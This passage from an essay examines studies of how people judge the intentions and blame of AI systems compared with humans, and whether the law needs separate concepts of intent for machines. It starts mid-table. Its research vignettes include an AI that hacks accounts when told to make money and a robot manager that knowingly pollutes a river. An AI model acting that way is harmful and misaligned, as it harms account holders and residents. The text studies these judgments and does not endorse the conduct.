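| Hacked the accounts as instructed | 62 | 84 | 47 | 87 |
| Told the other to make money | 27 | 51 | 26 | 50 |
| Was told to make money and chose to hack | 80 | 93 | 74 | 94 |

Participants rated the human higher than the AI in every row. The gap in blame is widest when both follow an instruction to hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less autonomous, because a human can easily refuse.

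### A crash at a junction

People may judge a machine more harshly at first and then change their minds. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people about a crash in which a taxi driver or a self-driving car hits another car and injures its driver. When people knew only these facts, they blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64 versus 60 out of 100).

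They then learned five more facts, including whether the driver or self-driving car had hit the other car intentionally and whether it had tried to prevent the crash. After that, blame did not differ overall between human and machine. The opinions people form about AI from a headline may therefore differ from those they would hold after hearing the evidence.

Learning that the crash was intentional raised blame by about 12 points for the taxi driver but only 6 for the self-driving car. People may not take the word "intentional" literally when it describes a car. Or they may accept that the car acted intentionally and hold someone else responsible for its intentions. The second explanation has some support, since people blamed the self-driving car's company far more than the taxi driver's (68 against 35).

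The design may have weakened the effect of intention. The researchers combined the five facts at random, so some participants read that a driver had intentionally caused a crash that nobody could have foreseen. Participants could reasonably have doubted such a description.

### What people mean by "wants"

People often use mental words for machines without meaning much by them. *We Lack a Shared Understanding* counts 278,000 results for phrases such as "my phone wants to" and 147,000 for phrases such as "my phone hates". Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants were using mental words this way by offering them weaker descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution or that it "knew" about it, with "knew" in quotation marks. Participants didn't prefer the weaker descriptions for the robot any more than for the human.

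The philosopher Daniel Dennett said we take the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Researchers often use questionnaires to find out whether people take this stance towards robots. One shows 34 picture stories about a humanoid robot and asks people to choose between a mental description and a mechanical one. In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) objects that such questionnaires show whether people attribute beliefs and desires to the robot, but not whether they expect it to act rationally on them.

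To adapt one of Datteri's examples, suppose two people both say that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes its charger is in the kitchen. Someone then shuts the kitchen door, but the vacuum can still get there through the hall. One person assumes the vacuum is rational and expects it to take the hall. The other assumes it follows a fixed rule of heading straight for the kitchen and expects it to keep bumping into the door. They would give the same answer on a questionnaire about what the vacuum wants, but only the first person's prediction matches how an agent with that intention would behave under the formal definitions.

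Conversely, someone may insist that a machine has no desires and still expect it to find the most efficient route to its goal. A person who answers "no" when asked whether a robot wanted something might therefore make exactly the predictions that follow from the formal definitions.

Researchers could deal with this by asking about behaviour as well. In the potato story, they could ask whether Jarvis would have switched to a harmless fertiliser that worked just as well. The answers would show whether people think the robot was aiming for the yield or the pollution, whatever they mean by "wanted".

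### One definition or two

If we fit one definition to people's judgments of humans and another to their judgments of machines, the two could give different results for agents that have the same beliefs and values.

Quillien and German's definition shows how this might happen. In their account, people compare an agent's actual attitude with the one they consider normal. Suppose people expect a human farm manager to care enough about clean water to reject the fertiliser, but don't expect this of a robot. They would then say that the human polluted the water intentionally, because a normal attitude would have prevented the pollution, but that the robot did not. Under the counterfactual definitions, neither the human nor the robot would have intended the pollution.

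A company could then escape a rule against intentional pollution by replacing its manager with a robot that makes the same decisions for the same reasons, because the pollution would no longer count as intentional. This would give firms another reason to use algorithms where the law restrains people, an incentive Ashton warned about in financial trading.

But when people's verdicts differ, they may still be using the same concept and making different assumptions about the facts. In the hacking experiment, participants may have assumed that the AI had no real choice about following instructions. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can intend an action only if it has an alternative, so the definition would also treat an AI that cannot refuse differently from a human who can.

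Carro and Lagnado could test this by telling participants that the AI can refuse illegal instructions and often does. If people then judged the AI and the human alike, one definition would be enough. If they still judged the AI more leniently, that would be better evidence of a separate standard for machines, especially if the researchers also asked about intention.

So far, the evidence that people have two concepts of intent, one for humans and one for machines, is weak. In several of these studies people blame humans and machines differently, but blame depends on much more than intent. When researchers asked directly about states of mind, people gave similar answers for humans and robots about knowing of pollution, wanting it and intending to deceive. Their answers differed for artistic intentions, but those matter less to someone looking for deception.

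### Whose opinion should count

One way to settle disagreements between judges is to take the average opinion. Malle and Nelson argued in 2003 that the law should adopt lay concepts of intention, because this would make the law clearer and reconcile it with how people understand behaviour. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde reply that this makes sense only if lay people share a single concept and apply it systematically. The disagreeing minority suggests that they don't share one, and the severity effect, if it is real, suggests that they don't apply it systematically.

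Averages can also mislead. If half of a group rates an action 1 out of 7 for intentionality and the other half rates it 7, the average is 4, a rating nobody gave. Counting votes avoids this problem and works well enough in the chairman case, where the majority is very large. But a vote still depends on what the voters know. In the car crash experiment, adding a few facts removed the difference between human and machine, so whoever writes the description of a case has some control over the result.

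Considered opinion seems better, since it lets people correct their mistakes. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde propose asking judges which concept of intention they accept and comparing this with their answers about cases. Suppose a judge says that nobody does something intentionally without wanting it to happen, and then says the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. She has made a mistake by her own standard, and we can ask her which statement she would rather give up.

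This method is attractive because it corrects people only by standards they accept. It may not produce agreement, because one judge may give up the principle and another the verdict. We also shouldn't expect reflection to lead everyone to accept the formal definitions, since even people with unlimited time to think judged harm and help very differently.

We should defer to experts on questions within their expertise. Law professors are much better than lay people at applying the Model Penal Code, and developers are better placed to predict what a system will do if someone guarantees an outcome. But neither skill shows whether a harm that a system foresees and accepts should count as intended. Despite their legal knowledge, most of the French judges answered Knobe's questions as people in a Manhattan park did.

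The remaining candidates are the people the decision affects. Residents of the town downstream from the factory have a strong claim to help decide which harms the company may cause, but a much weaker claim to decide what the system was aiming at, because losing the fish gives them no special knowledge of its aims. Their loss may even distort their judgment, and no court would let them sit on the jury. They can reasonably demand that someone test the system for the harms they care about, for example by checking whether it would have used a free filter.

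It is also hard to say who is affected. The company's employees would suffer if a regulator shut the factory down, and a definition the regulator adopts for this case will also apply to towns with other factories. Ashton's objection that a computer scientist has no democratic standing to define intent for everyone also applies to a meeting of the residents. A legislature has that standing, but in England and Wales, Parliament has left much of the question to the good sense of jurors.
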